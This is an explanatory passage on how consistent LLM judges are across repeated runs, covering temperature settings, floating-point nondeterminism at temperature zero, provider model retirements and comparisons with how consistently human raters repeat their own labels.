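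Temperature is another likely cause. Hackl and colleagues set it to zero. Stureborg and colleagues don't give a temperature with their figure of 0.587, but they used 1.0 for the repeated samples that they averaged into scores. They also used a ten-point scale, which leaves more room for small differences than a five-star scale does. When they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for scores from 1 to 100, most fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at 90 and 95, so a very fine scale doesn't necessarily add much detail.

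Even when the model, settings and day are the same, self-agreement depends on what the judge has to assess. In *Automatically Suggesting Diverse Example Sentences for L2 Japanese Learners* (2025), GPT-4 repeatedly rated sentences for language learners at nearly deterministic settings. Its ratings agreed very well on a sentence's difficulty level and fairly well on which sentences to reject, but less well on whether a word had the intended sense, how varied the syntax was, and how to rank the competing systems. Human raters showed a similar pattern, with low agreement on most qualities other than difficulty.

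Hackl and colleagues also ran a harder test of consistency than repeating a prompt, rewording the answers in the style of the rapper Warren G while trying to keep the economics intact. The average content rating changed by only 0.06 stars, and they concluded that GPT-4 could separate content from style. But the changes in individual content ratings had a standard deviation of 1.33 stars on a five-star scale. Some of this variation may have come from rewrites that blurred the argument. Still, GPT-4 rated identical answers almost identically but often changed its rating considerably when an answer was reworded.

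### Three judges, three runs each

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three open-weight models as judges: Llama 3.1 70B, a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 3 32B. Each model judged every item three times with the same prompt and settings. In SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. In SummEval, it scores summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. In MT-Bench, it picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie.

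The table shows self-agreement on SummaC and MT-Bench. It also shows how well each judge matched SummaC's human labels, measured by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, single run (± standard deviation) | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, greedy decoding |
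|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% ± 2.1 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% ± 0.5 | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% ± 0.3 | 80.6% | 79.2% |

None of the alphas reaches 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of items. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs and found that adding runs had no significant effect on self-agreement.

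On MT-Bench, different human raters agreed with each other at an alpha of only 0.48, and two of the three models agreed with themselves slightly more than that. On SummEval, self-agreement again depended on the quality being rated. Qwen 3 and the DeepSeek model gave stable ratings for coherence and factual consistency but very unstable ones for fluency, where Llama 3.1 was the most stable of the three.

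Taking a majority vote improved accuracy for all three judges, and for Qwen 3 and the DeepSeek model the vote was more accurate than the best single run. If a judge returns the right label 70% of the time on some item, a majority of three runs is right with probability 3(0.7²) − 2(0.7³) = 0.78. If it returns the right label only 30% of the time, the majority is right 22% of the time. Voting therefore improves overall accuracy only if the judge usually returns the right label on enough of its uncertain items.

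Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching off sampling hurts performance, but their figures support only the weaker claim that greedy decoding was no better than one sampled run and, for two of the judges, clearly worse than a vote across runs. Greedy decoding scored 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average single run, a difference no larger than the usual variation between runs.

One reason may be that Qwen 3 and the DeepSeek model generate reasoning before they answer. When a judge does this, greedy decoding may not return its most common verdict.

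Averaging repeated scores doesn't always help, as Stureborg and colleagues found with GPT-4. They compared one score at temperature zero with the average of ten scores at temperature 1.0. On a five-point scale, averaging raised the correlation with experts (Kendall's tau) from 0.34 to 0.40. On a ten-point scale, it lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.39. Averaging breaks ties, which helps most on a short scale, but the higher temperature may have made each score worse. The comparison changed both the averaging and the temperature, so it can't separate their effects.

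### Temperature and agreement with people

Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested six temperatures from 0.01 to 3.0, with ten repeats at each. Their main judges were two open-weight models, Qwen3-Next 80B and Gemma 3 27B, which judged pairs of answers to 350 MT-Bench questions that already had human labels. The models either compared the two answers directly or scored each one, with the higher score winning. They used each format with and without written reasoning.

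In the table, "self" is the share of consecutive repeats that gave the same verdict, and "human" is the share of verdicts that matched the human label.

| Judge and format | Self, T = 0.01 | Self, T = 1 | Self, T = 3 | Human, T = 0.01 | Human, T = 1 | Human, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, pairwise | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-Next, pairwise with reasoning | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
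| Qwen3-Next, direct scoring | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3, pairwise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3, pairwise with reasoning | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3, direct scoring | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Between 0.01 and 1, agreement with people changed by at most 0.01 in these rows, while self-agreement fell by as much as 0.11. Direct scoring was more sensitive than pairwise comparison, probably because a one-point change in either score can create or break a tie.

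Self-agreement can fall this much without affecting human-model agreement because many of the lost repeats may be on items that divide people too. Suppose a judge prefers answer A with probability p, and a human rater prefers it with probability h. If neither declares a tie, they match with probability

ph + (1 − p)(1 − h)

Suppose a model chooses between two labels, giving its more likely label with probability p, and that label matches a human rater's with probability h. If h is 0.55, lowering p from 1 to 0.7 reduces the model's self-agreement from 1 to 0.58, but its agreement with the human only falls from 0.55 to 0.52. If h is 0.9, the same change reduces agreement with the human from 0.90 to 0.66. Temperature has its largest effect on the model's close calls, so it reduces agreement with people only slightly if they also find those cases close.

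When Qwen3-Next wrote its reasoning before a pairwise verdict, a script could not extract a usable verdict from 37% of its replies at a temperature of 3, compared with 4% at 0.01. Li and colleagues think these formatting failures explain much of the decline in agreement with people at high temperatures.

Li and colleagues also report strong negative correlations between temperature and agreement with the reference labels, from −0.82 to −0.93. These correlations show that agreement fell consistently as temperature rose, but not how much it fell. They estimated that temperatures of 1.5 and above reduced agreement by only about 0.01 to 0.03 compared with lower temperatures, and self-agreement by 0.10 to 0.17. Those estimates include 150 questions from another benchmark, for which GPT-5.4 supplied the reference labels instead of people.

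Qwen3-Next's verdicts on MT-Bench were far more consistent than Qwen 3's were in Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiment. If Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61% of items, at most 74% of its pairs of runs can have matched. At a temperature of 1, 96% of Qwen3-Next's pairs matched without reasoning and 90% with it. Haldar and Hockenmaier used Qwen 3 as a reasoning model, and a long chain of reasoning gives two runs more chances to diverge. Their prompts and choice of items also differed from those of Li and colleagues, so reasoning may not be the whole explanation.

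Temperature had a clearer effect on agreement with people when Stureborg and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, averaging ten scores per summary at each setting. The model's correlation with experts fell steadily as the temperature rose if it scored without reasoning first, but if it reasoned first, the correlation rose sharply up to a temperature of about 0.5, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that more varied explanations made the average more robust. Even so, a single score given at temperature zero without reasoning correlated better with experts than the best average with reasoning.

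### Models respond differently to the same setting

Lowering the temperature affects the consistency of some models' scores more than others. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five commercial models score answers from a company's chatbot for relevance, accuracy and completeness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model scored each answer ten times at a temperature of 1 and ten times at 0.

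At temperature zero, the variation almost disappeared for Gemini 2.5 Flash and clearly shrank for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It changed little for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Haiku's completeness scores became slightly less stable. The models' average scores were about the same at both temperatures. Variation at temperature zero has causes other than sampling, which the next section covers.

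Completeness was generally the least stable of the three qualities. A few items could be very unstable even when the average variation was low. At a temperature of 1, Gemini gave most answers the same accuracy score every time, but its scores for a few answers switched between 0 and 1. If a company used such scores to decide which customer queries needed human attention, the decision for those few would depend on the run.

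Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found no consistent trend at all above zero. Their three judges, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, picked the best of five answers to 55 questions from three benchmarks. Each judge repeated every choice 100 times at each of five temperatures. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty measured reliability with McDonald's omega, which estimates how much of the variation in the combined verdicts reflects something that all the repeats share. The formula is

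ω = (Σλ_i)² / [(Σλ_i)² + Σθ_i]

where λ_i is how strongly repeat i reflects the shared verdict and θ_i is its error variance, assuming that errors in different repeats are independent.

Omega was 1 for every judge and benchmark at temperature zero. As the temperature rose from 0.25 to 1, Gemma's omega on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, fell from 0.77 to 0.64, while Llama 3's rose from 0.53 to 0.63.

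These values are difficult to interpret. Omega measures the reliability of all 100 repeats combined, which should be high even for a noisy judge. If the repeats were interchangeable, an omega of 0.7 would imply a correlation of only about 0.02 between any two of them, which seems far too low for a temperature of 0.25. The samples were also small, with one question from each benchmark category, and MT-Bench has only eight categories. The lack of a trend may therefore be due more to problems with the estimates than to how the judges behave.

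They also calculated the agreement among the three judges separately for each of the 100 repeats at a temperature of 0.25. It ranged from 0.17 to 1.00, although half of the values fell between 0.40 and 0.47. A researcher who ran the panel once could have reported a value anywhere in that range, but most likely one in or near the 0.40 to 0.47 band.

### Averages, rankings and close calls

Sunkavalli's audit of Brazilian practice essays shows that noise can be large for a single essay but almost vanish from an average. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any scores. To isolate the effect of sampling, Sunkavalli also had six cheap judges score 125 of the essays three times at temperature zero. Sunkavalli added five costlier judges to this test later, so their results are exploratory.

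One of the cheap judges became deterministic at temperature zero, which is why the 38% to 100% range given earlier reaches 100%. For the five more expensive judges, sampling caused only 44% to 61% of the variation between repeats, so much of it remained at temperature zero. The judges' average scores barely depended on the temperature.

The variance between repeats was 1,877, so one essay's repeat scores typically had a standard deviation of about 43 points. When a judge scores all 977 essays once, the same noise gives the average score a standard deviation of only 43 / √977 ≈ 1.4 points.

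Changing the model affected average scores much more than changing the temperature did. The average fell by 133 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 and rose by 125 when Amazon's Nova 2 Lite replaced Nova Lite. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted scores by more than chance would explain. A school that switched judge models between two year groups could mistake such a shift for a change in its students' writing.

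Scoring the same essays with both versions would reveal most of these shifts. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest, a fall of 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, required about 100 essays. This check would also have helped Hackl and colleagues find out whether GPT-4 really had become stricter or more lenient by July.

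Rankings can also stay stable when scores are very noisy, if the items differ enough. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to rewrite its replies step by step to be more or less sycophantic (eager to please the user), producing seven levels of sycophancy. A judge's average scores had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the intended levels at each of three temperatures, although the variance between repeat scores for the same reply grew about tenfold. This is reassuring for similar comparisons, but averaging had already removed much of the noise, and the levels were deliberately different.

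Rankings are less reliable when two systems' scores are close. Suppose two systems each write 50 essays, a judge scores each essay once, and the noise is the 43 points from Sunkavalli's audit. The difference between the two average scores then has a standard deviation of about 9 points from noise alone. If one system is truly 5 points better by that judge's standards, the judge will still rank it below the other in more than a quarter of runs.

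Sampling noise matters most when a single call decides a borderline case, so extra calls are most useful for essays near the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 600 and a judge's scores for an essay would average 620 over endless repeats. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 43 points, the essay fails about 32% of the time on a single call and about 21% of the time on the average of three calls. An essay that averages 700 fails about 1% of the time on a single call.

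Even perfectly repeatable scores can put many essays on the wrong side of that mark. In Sunkavalli's test, Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges, failed 56% of all the essays when human scores would have passed them. Correcting its average with 100 human-scored essays reduced that share to 10%, but the corrected scores passed another 16% that the human scores would have failed.

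## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same verdict

Temperature zero does not guarantee that a model will repeat itself exactly. Greedy decoding removes chance from the choice of each token, but it chooses by comparing logits, and a server can calculate slightly different logits for the same prompt from one call to the next. Researchers often treat temperature zero as a guarantee anyway. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), which had models answer study questions at several temperatures, started at 0.1 on the grounds that zero "would result in deterministic behaviour".

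### How the same prompt gets different logits

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it gets 1234 and rounds to 1230. Adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

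Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a short program adds eight numbers that should sum to zero. Shuffling and re-adding them 10,000 times produces 102 different totals.

A language model does a huge number of additions to compute each logit. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, rejects a common explanation for why the order of these additions changes, which is that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most of these models, has many cores working in parallel and adds their results in whatever order they finish. The software that runs language models almost never adds numbers that way, and repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives results that are identical to the last bit.

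The order of the additions depends on how many other people are using the server, because it processes requests together in batches whose size varies with demand. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial sums. This is faster, but it changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. An identical batch would give an identical result, but a user controls only their own request. Batch size can also change results on other types of chip.

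These differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is chosen. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied, because greedy decoding picks the token with the higher logit, however small the gap. Many models run in bfloat16, a compact number format that can store only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If a judge's logits for verdicts A and B are 20.125 and 20, they are one rounding step apart. By the formula given earlier, that judge would choose A 53% of the time at a temperature of 1. At temperature zero it should always choose A, but a small rounding difference can make it choose B. Rounding errors also build up through the model's layers, so the shift can be larger than one step.

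Once two runs differ by one token, the model generates the rest of each reply from different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City".

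The figure of 8% would be far too pessimistic for verdicts. Both versions of the birthplace in that example are correct, and two differently worded comparisons of the same essays will often reach the same conclusion. Still, rounding has more chances to change the verdict when a judge reasons first, because it can alter any of hundreds of tokens instead of a single letter. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can alter greedy replies significantly. Reasoning models were especially vulnerable, because small rounding differences in early tokens could lead to different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy.

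*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that some judge models changed their votes between runs at temperature zero when choosing the safer of two replies. It suggests that this may not be a defect, because rounding can change a vote only if the judge rated the two replies about equally safe. This makes sense for a judge that gives its verdict immediately, but it is less convincing for one that reasons first, because the near-tie may have been between two words early in the reasoning. Xu's fact-checking experiment showed that, once the reasoning is written, a judge can assign almost all the probability to one verdict word.

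### Fixing the order of the additions

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by rewriting the parts of the software that add long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition never depends on the batch size. Engineers call such software batch-invariant. The lab had to change three operations: a step that rescales the numbers between layers, matrix multiplication, and attention, which combines information from earlier tokens.

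Attention was the hardest operation to make batch-invariant. The usual software splits a long text into as many equal parts as it needs to keep the cores busy, so a text of 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts, giving three of 256 tokens and one of 232, so the boundaries stay the same however busy the server is.

With the new software, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. Thinking Machines Lab timed a smaller Qwen model generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. Improving the attention software cut the time to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the standard version. Thinking Machines Lab attributes much of the slowdown to attention software that had not yet been heavily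 optimised.

Other developers adopted the idea within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built on this work to offer deterministic replies in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

The fix helps researchers who run an open-weight judge on their own machines, but customers of a commercial provider can't choose the provider's software. It guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software versions. It also makes the outcome of a near-tie repeatable, but the options remain just as close.

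### How often verdicts change in practice

A 2026 audit found that aisev, a safety-testing tool from the Japan AI Safety Institute, did not set the temperature to zero. The tool uses a judge model to decide whether an AI system's replies pass or fail. The institute, a government body, aims to help developers check whether their systems meet safety standards, such as those for controlling harmful information (Japan AISI, 2026).

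Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that aisev called its judge model without setting a temperature or a seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). The model's provider therefore applied its default temperature of 1.0 without warning. Items near the pass/fail boundary then got different verdicts in identical runs. Over 20 runs, disagreement on a single item reached about 50%, the level expected if its verdicts were random.

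Setting the temperature to zero made verdicts more consistent but didn't make them identical. Tamba made 690 calls to models of three sizes from two providers, using five combinations of sampling settings. Between one and two of the seven borderline items still changed verdict between runs. This happened even with top-k set to 1, which forces the model to take its most probable token. Because that setting removes random sampling, the model's probabilities must have differed between calls, as they would if batching changed the rounding.

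The audit's flip rate of one or two items in seven applies to borderline items, which are the most likely to flip. If 5% of a test's items were borderline and they flipped at this rate, only about 1% of all its items would be unstable. The sample is also so small that two flips in seven are compatible with a true rate among borderline items of anywhere from about 4% to 71%. The audit is therefore better evidence that temperature zero can fail on a real safety tool than of how often it does.

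Greedy decoding looks steadier in *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models treat people differently because of their names when screening job applicants, assessing loans or triaging patients. A model using greedy decoding repeated its decision 99.5% of the time and its score 97.3% of the time. Decisions had two options and scores had at least five, so a small change could alter the score without altering the decision. These rates are compatible with Tamba's if few of the cases were close calls.

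Bohacek and colleagues also found a little variation at temperature zero when they ran their sycophancy judge five times on each of 30 replies. The standard deviation of a reply's five scores averaged 0.07, compared with 1.01 at a temperature of 1. If the judge gave whole-number scores, 0.07 is about what would result if five of the 30 replies each had one score that differed by a point from the other four.

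Even a little noise can look like a real difference if researchers compare the spread of many scores with the gap between two. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread of average scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two repeat runs, got a ratio of about 2.4 and took it as a sign of substantial discrimination. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random draws is on average 2.25 times the gap between two draws, so noise alone would produce a ratio almost that high. A researcher could make the same mistake by running a judge twice to measure its noise, then comparing that gap with the spread of scores across six systems.

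Rounding may also explain the variation that remained at temperature zero in Sunkavalli's essay audit and in Lau's test of two Claude models. This is hard to confirm because customers can't see what else was in the batch, and the provider might have changed something else between calls.

### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Several of the newest models don't let users set the temperature to zero. Anthropic introduced this restriction with Claude Opus 4.7, which launched on 16 April 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. Anthropic now returns an error if a request to that model or a later Opus model sets a temperature other than the default. Its developer instructions also say that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models.

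The newest guides also restrict the use of temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave it out, and these models always automatically adjust when and how much they reason. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature from any request that uses reasoning, and two of the GPT-6 models don't allow reasoning to be switched off. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, accepts a temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 but ignores it.

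| Model | What happens to a temperature of zero |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, directly from Anthropic | The request fails with an error |
| Claude Sonnet 5, through OpenRouter | The request succeeds, but the setting has no effect |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Developers have to leave the setting out |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Developers have to remove the setting |
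| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Developers have to remove the setting unless reasoning is off |

Someone who requested temperature zero for Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter would get normal replies. With no error to show that something was wrong, they could sincerely report in a paper that the judge ran at temperature zero.

Losing the temperature setting probably reduces accuracy only slightly. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) varied the temperature of judges that were checking how AI agents used software tools, and agreement with the reference scores changed by at most 0.25 percentage points. The temperature experiments described earlier also found small effects. Losing the setting affects reproducibility more, and reproducibility was already imperfect.

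OpenAI's reasoning models also no longer return token probabilities. Without them, researchers can't weight each possible score by its probability, the method that raised GPT-4o's accuracy in experiments by Wang, Zhang and Choi. Researchers would instead have to call the judge many times to estimate the spread of scores.

*Safer or Luckier?* also recommends repeated calls for judges whose votes change at temperature zero. Repeated calls can make a result more reproducible but may barely improve its accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took majority votes over repeated calls on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time on a single call and 48.2% with a vote over five calls. The correlation between the errors of repeated calls was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and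 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models.

### When the provider replaces the judge

Over months or years, a verdict can also change because the provider has replaced the model. This makes the early GPT-4 studies hard to repeat. OpenAI named GPT-4's first two fixed versions by date, gpt-4-0314 (14 March 2023) and gpt-4-0613 (13 June 2023). In September 2025, OpenAI announced on its *Deprecations* page that it would shut down gpt-4-0314 and two preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo on 26 March 2026, and recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 instead. Microsoft, which also sold access to GPT-4, had set an earlier retirement date of 6 June 2025 for both original versions and suggested moving to GPT-4o.

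OpenAI says a model stops accepting requests through the company's standard interface after it is shut down. Researchers therefore can't regrade Hackl and colleagues' economics answers with both original versions to test whether GPT-4 changed before the July 2023 round. The timing is consistent with a change, because the June version came out shortly before that round.

Some software replaces retired models automatically. Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* explains that Make, a platform for automating office tasks, would send requests for the retired GPT-4 versions to GPT-4.1, though the old model's name might still appear in the menu. A company that used Make to score text could therefore have switched to GPT-4.1 while its settings still named GPT-4.

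The replacement models are retired too. In October 2026, a user on OpenAI's developer forum gave 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Notice periods vary. OpenAI announced the end of gpt-4-0314 six months ahead, while its 2026 *Deprecation notice* gave three to six months for another group of models. AWS promises to keep Claude Opus 4.7 available only until April 2027, a year after its launch. A study that takes a year to design, run and publish could appear after the model it used as a judge has been shut down.

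Fixed versions, often called snapshots, are meant to prevent unannounced changes to a model. Their names used to include a date, but many no longer do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots lock in a specific version, yet the only one it lists is "gpt-6-astra", the same as the model's general name. Anthropic states that "claude-opus-5" is a fixed version even though its name has no date. A reader who finds an undated name in a paper has to check the provider's policy to know whether it refers to a fixed version.

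A judge can change during a study. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, tested twenty models on nearly 3,000 questions about companies' annual reports. Claude Opus 4.6 graded most of the answers, but Claude Opus 4.8 graded those of the last four models, with the same instructions. If the newer judge was stricter or more lenient, that difference affected the four models' scores.

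Yang and colleagues tested how much changing the judge matters. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. Three of their datasets contained pairs of answers with a known preference, so they could check in 18 comparisons whether each step up in size or release made the judge more accurate.

Only two of the 18 steps made a significant difference after Yang and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Both were from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size. Accuracy rose from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, and it also rose on a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. No MiniMax update changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. Larger models weren't always more accurate. On PandaLM, a dataset of more general comparisons, the largest Qwen3 model was right 77% of the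 time and the smallest 78%.

The MiniMax updates may still have changed individual verdicts. Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the number of items that only the old judge got right with the number that only the new judge got right. Suppose each judge is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs, including 60 that the other gets wrong. The test finds no difference, even though 120 verdicts have changed. If most of those pairs involve the same system, its rank can change too.

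The results are also consistent with Sunkavalli's finding that every version change shifted the average essay score. A harsher judge lowers every score in direct scoring, but pairwise accuracy can stay the same because the harshness applies to both answers.

Yang and colleagues point out that accuracy alone can't explain why a result changed after the judge was replaced. The new judge may be better, or it may have different biases or do poorly on a particular type of item. The script that extracts verdicts might also parse its replies differently.

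## How GPT-4 compares with human raters on the same items

Human raters also change their verdicts, so a fair comparison would set a model's self-agreement against theirs. But researchers rarely measure human self-agreement. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found that 56 of more than 80,000 reported it. Over half of those were about machine translation.

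### How often people repeat their own verdicts

Abercrombie and colleagues asked crowdworkers in the United States to label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then to label the same texts again two weeks later. Sixteen people completed both rounds. The tasks were to decide whether a text was offensive; whether it was positive, negative or objective; whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither; and whether an expression referred to anything.

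| Task | Options | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Reference | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

No one was very consistent, with individual self-agreement ranging from 67.5% to 81.5%. An earlier study of hate speech labels found an average of 74.5% over a similar interval. The new figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary texts, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which the original annotators had disagreed. The number of options also affects how often labels match by chance. If all labels were equally common, chance-corrected self-agreement would be 0.49 for offensive language and 0.54 for sentiment, which reverses their order in the table.

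Much of the disagreement between raters may come from individual raters being inconsistent. Suppose each rater has a usual label for each text and gives it with probability p. Self-agreement of 74.4% on offensive language then implies a p of about 0.85. Two raters would agree 74.4% of the time on texts where they have the same usual label and 25.6% of the time where they have opposite ones. The observed agreement of 68.3% between raters therefore implies that they would agree on about seven texts in eight if they always gave their usual labels. This estimate is rough because it treats all texts as equally difficult and counts changes of mind as noise.

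Preferences between chatbot answers are no steadier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. The model had written one answer with access to stored facts about them and the other without. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). They kept 34 of the 46 choices they had first rated "much better" (74%) and 17 of the 29 rated "slightly better" (59%). The sample is too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable, though we would expect them to be. Switching to "about the same" counted as a change, so random answers would have matched less than 50% of the time.

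Two people can each be fairly consistent while disagreeing with each other. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers. Two of them, both experienced researchers, labelled uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate without knowing which set of papers each use came from. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, but on 80 hidden repeats, one gave the same label as before 61 times (76%) and the other 67 times (84%).

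Those percentages may still overstate how consistent the two raters were. The raters found only about one in ten uses from 2026 annoying. If the repeats had the same mix, someone who called a random tenth of them annoying each time would match their own labels 82% of the time.

Agreement is easier to compare when it is corrected for chance. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people read AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques the speaker used. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. Krippendorff's alpha, adapted to give partial credit when two sets of techniques overlap, was 0.44 for self-agreement and about 0.32 for agreement between different people.

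### Why human and model repeats are hard to compare

When people rate the same item twice within a short interval, they may answer from memory, which makes them look more consistent. In most of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, annotators saw the repeated items in the same session or the paper didn't make the interval clear. Two of the papers tested different intervals, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from one week to a month, and both found that self-agreement fell as the interval grew. A long interval, however, also gives people time to change their minds.

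People also get tired and lose interest. Of the 30 crowdworkers who began the first task in Abercrombie and colleagues' study, 14 did not complete both rounds of all four tasks, and inattention may explain some of the inconsistency among those who did.

Human raters also learn as they work. The annotators in the study of social influence took an average of 6.6 minutes per dialogue in the first round and 5.9 minutes in the second. The psychologists and communication experts among them listed an average of 2.3 possible consequences of giving in to the influence in the first round and 3.3 in the second. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret these changes as growing competence. If they are right, self-agreement was lower partly because the annotators improved, although the dialogues had no correct labels to confirm this.

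A judge model does none of this between separate calls. Researchers can also repeat a prompt within minutes, whereas the human repeats above were three days to several weeks apart, and two months apart for the four annotators in Chew and colleagues' data. A model that stays the same for those two months has nothing like a person's change of mind, but if the provider replaces it, its ratings may change much more than a person's would.

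Qwen3-Next's 96% self-agreement on MT-Bench can't fairly be compared with the ten ChatGPT users' 68%, because the texts, options and intervals were all different. A better experiment would give people and models the same items, hide the repeats among new ones, and correct both results for chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend collecting self-agreement data from human raters and treating it as an upper bound on what to expect from a model. That data would be useful, but a model could exceed the bound, because lowering the temperature can make it more consistent than any person.

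### GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench

The best-known evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for human raters comes from MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics, coding and the humanities, and gave every question a follow-up. For example, a model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with A.

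Six models answered all 80 questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, whom they describe as expert-level. Each judged answers to at least 20 questions, giving about 3,000 votes. The raters read instructions similar to GPT-4's prompt and could see a reference solution for some questions, such as those in mathematics.

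As before, Zheng and colleagues counted a GPT-4 verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. They defined agreement as the probability that two raters, one of each type, gave the same verdict on a random question. To compare humans with each other, they used verdicts from two different people. They calculated agreement once with ties included and once using only cases where both raters picked a winner.

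| Verdicts compared | First answer, with ties | First answer, without ties | Follow-up, with ties | Follow-up, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (direct scoring) and a person | 60% | 85% | 59% | 84% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and GPT-4 (direct scoring) | 70% | 97% | 70% | 95% |

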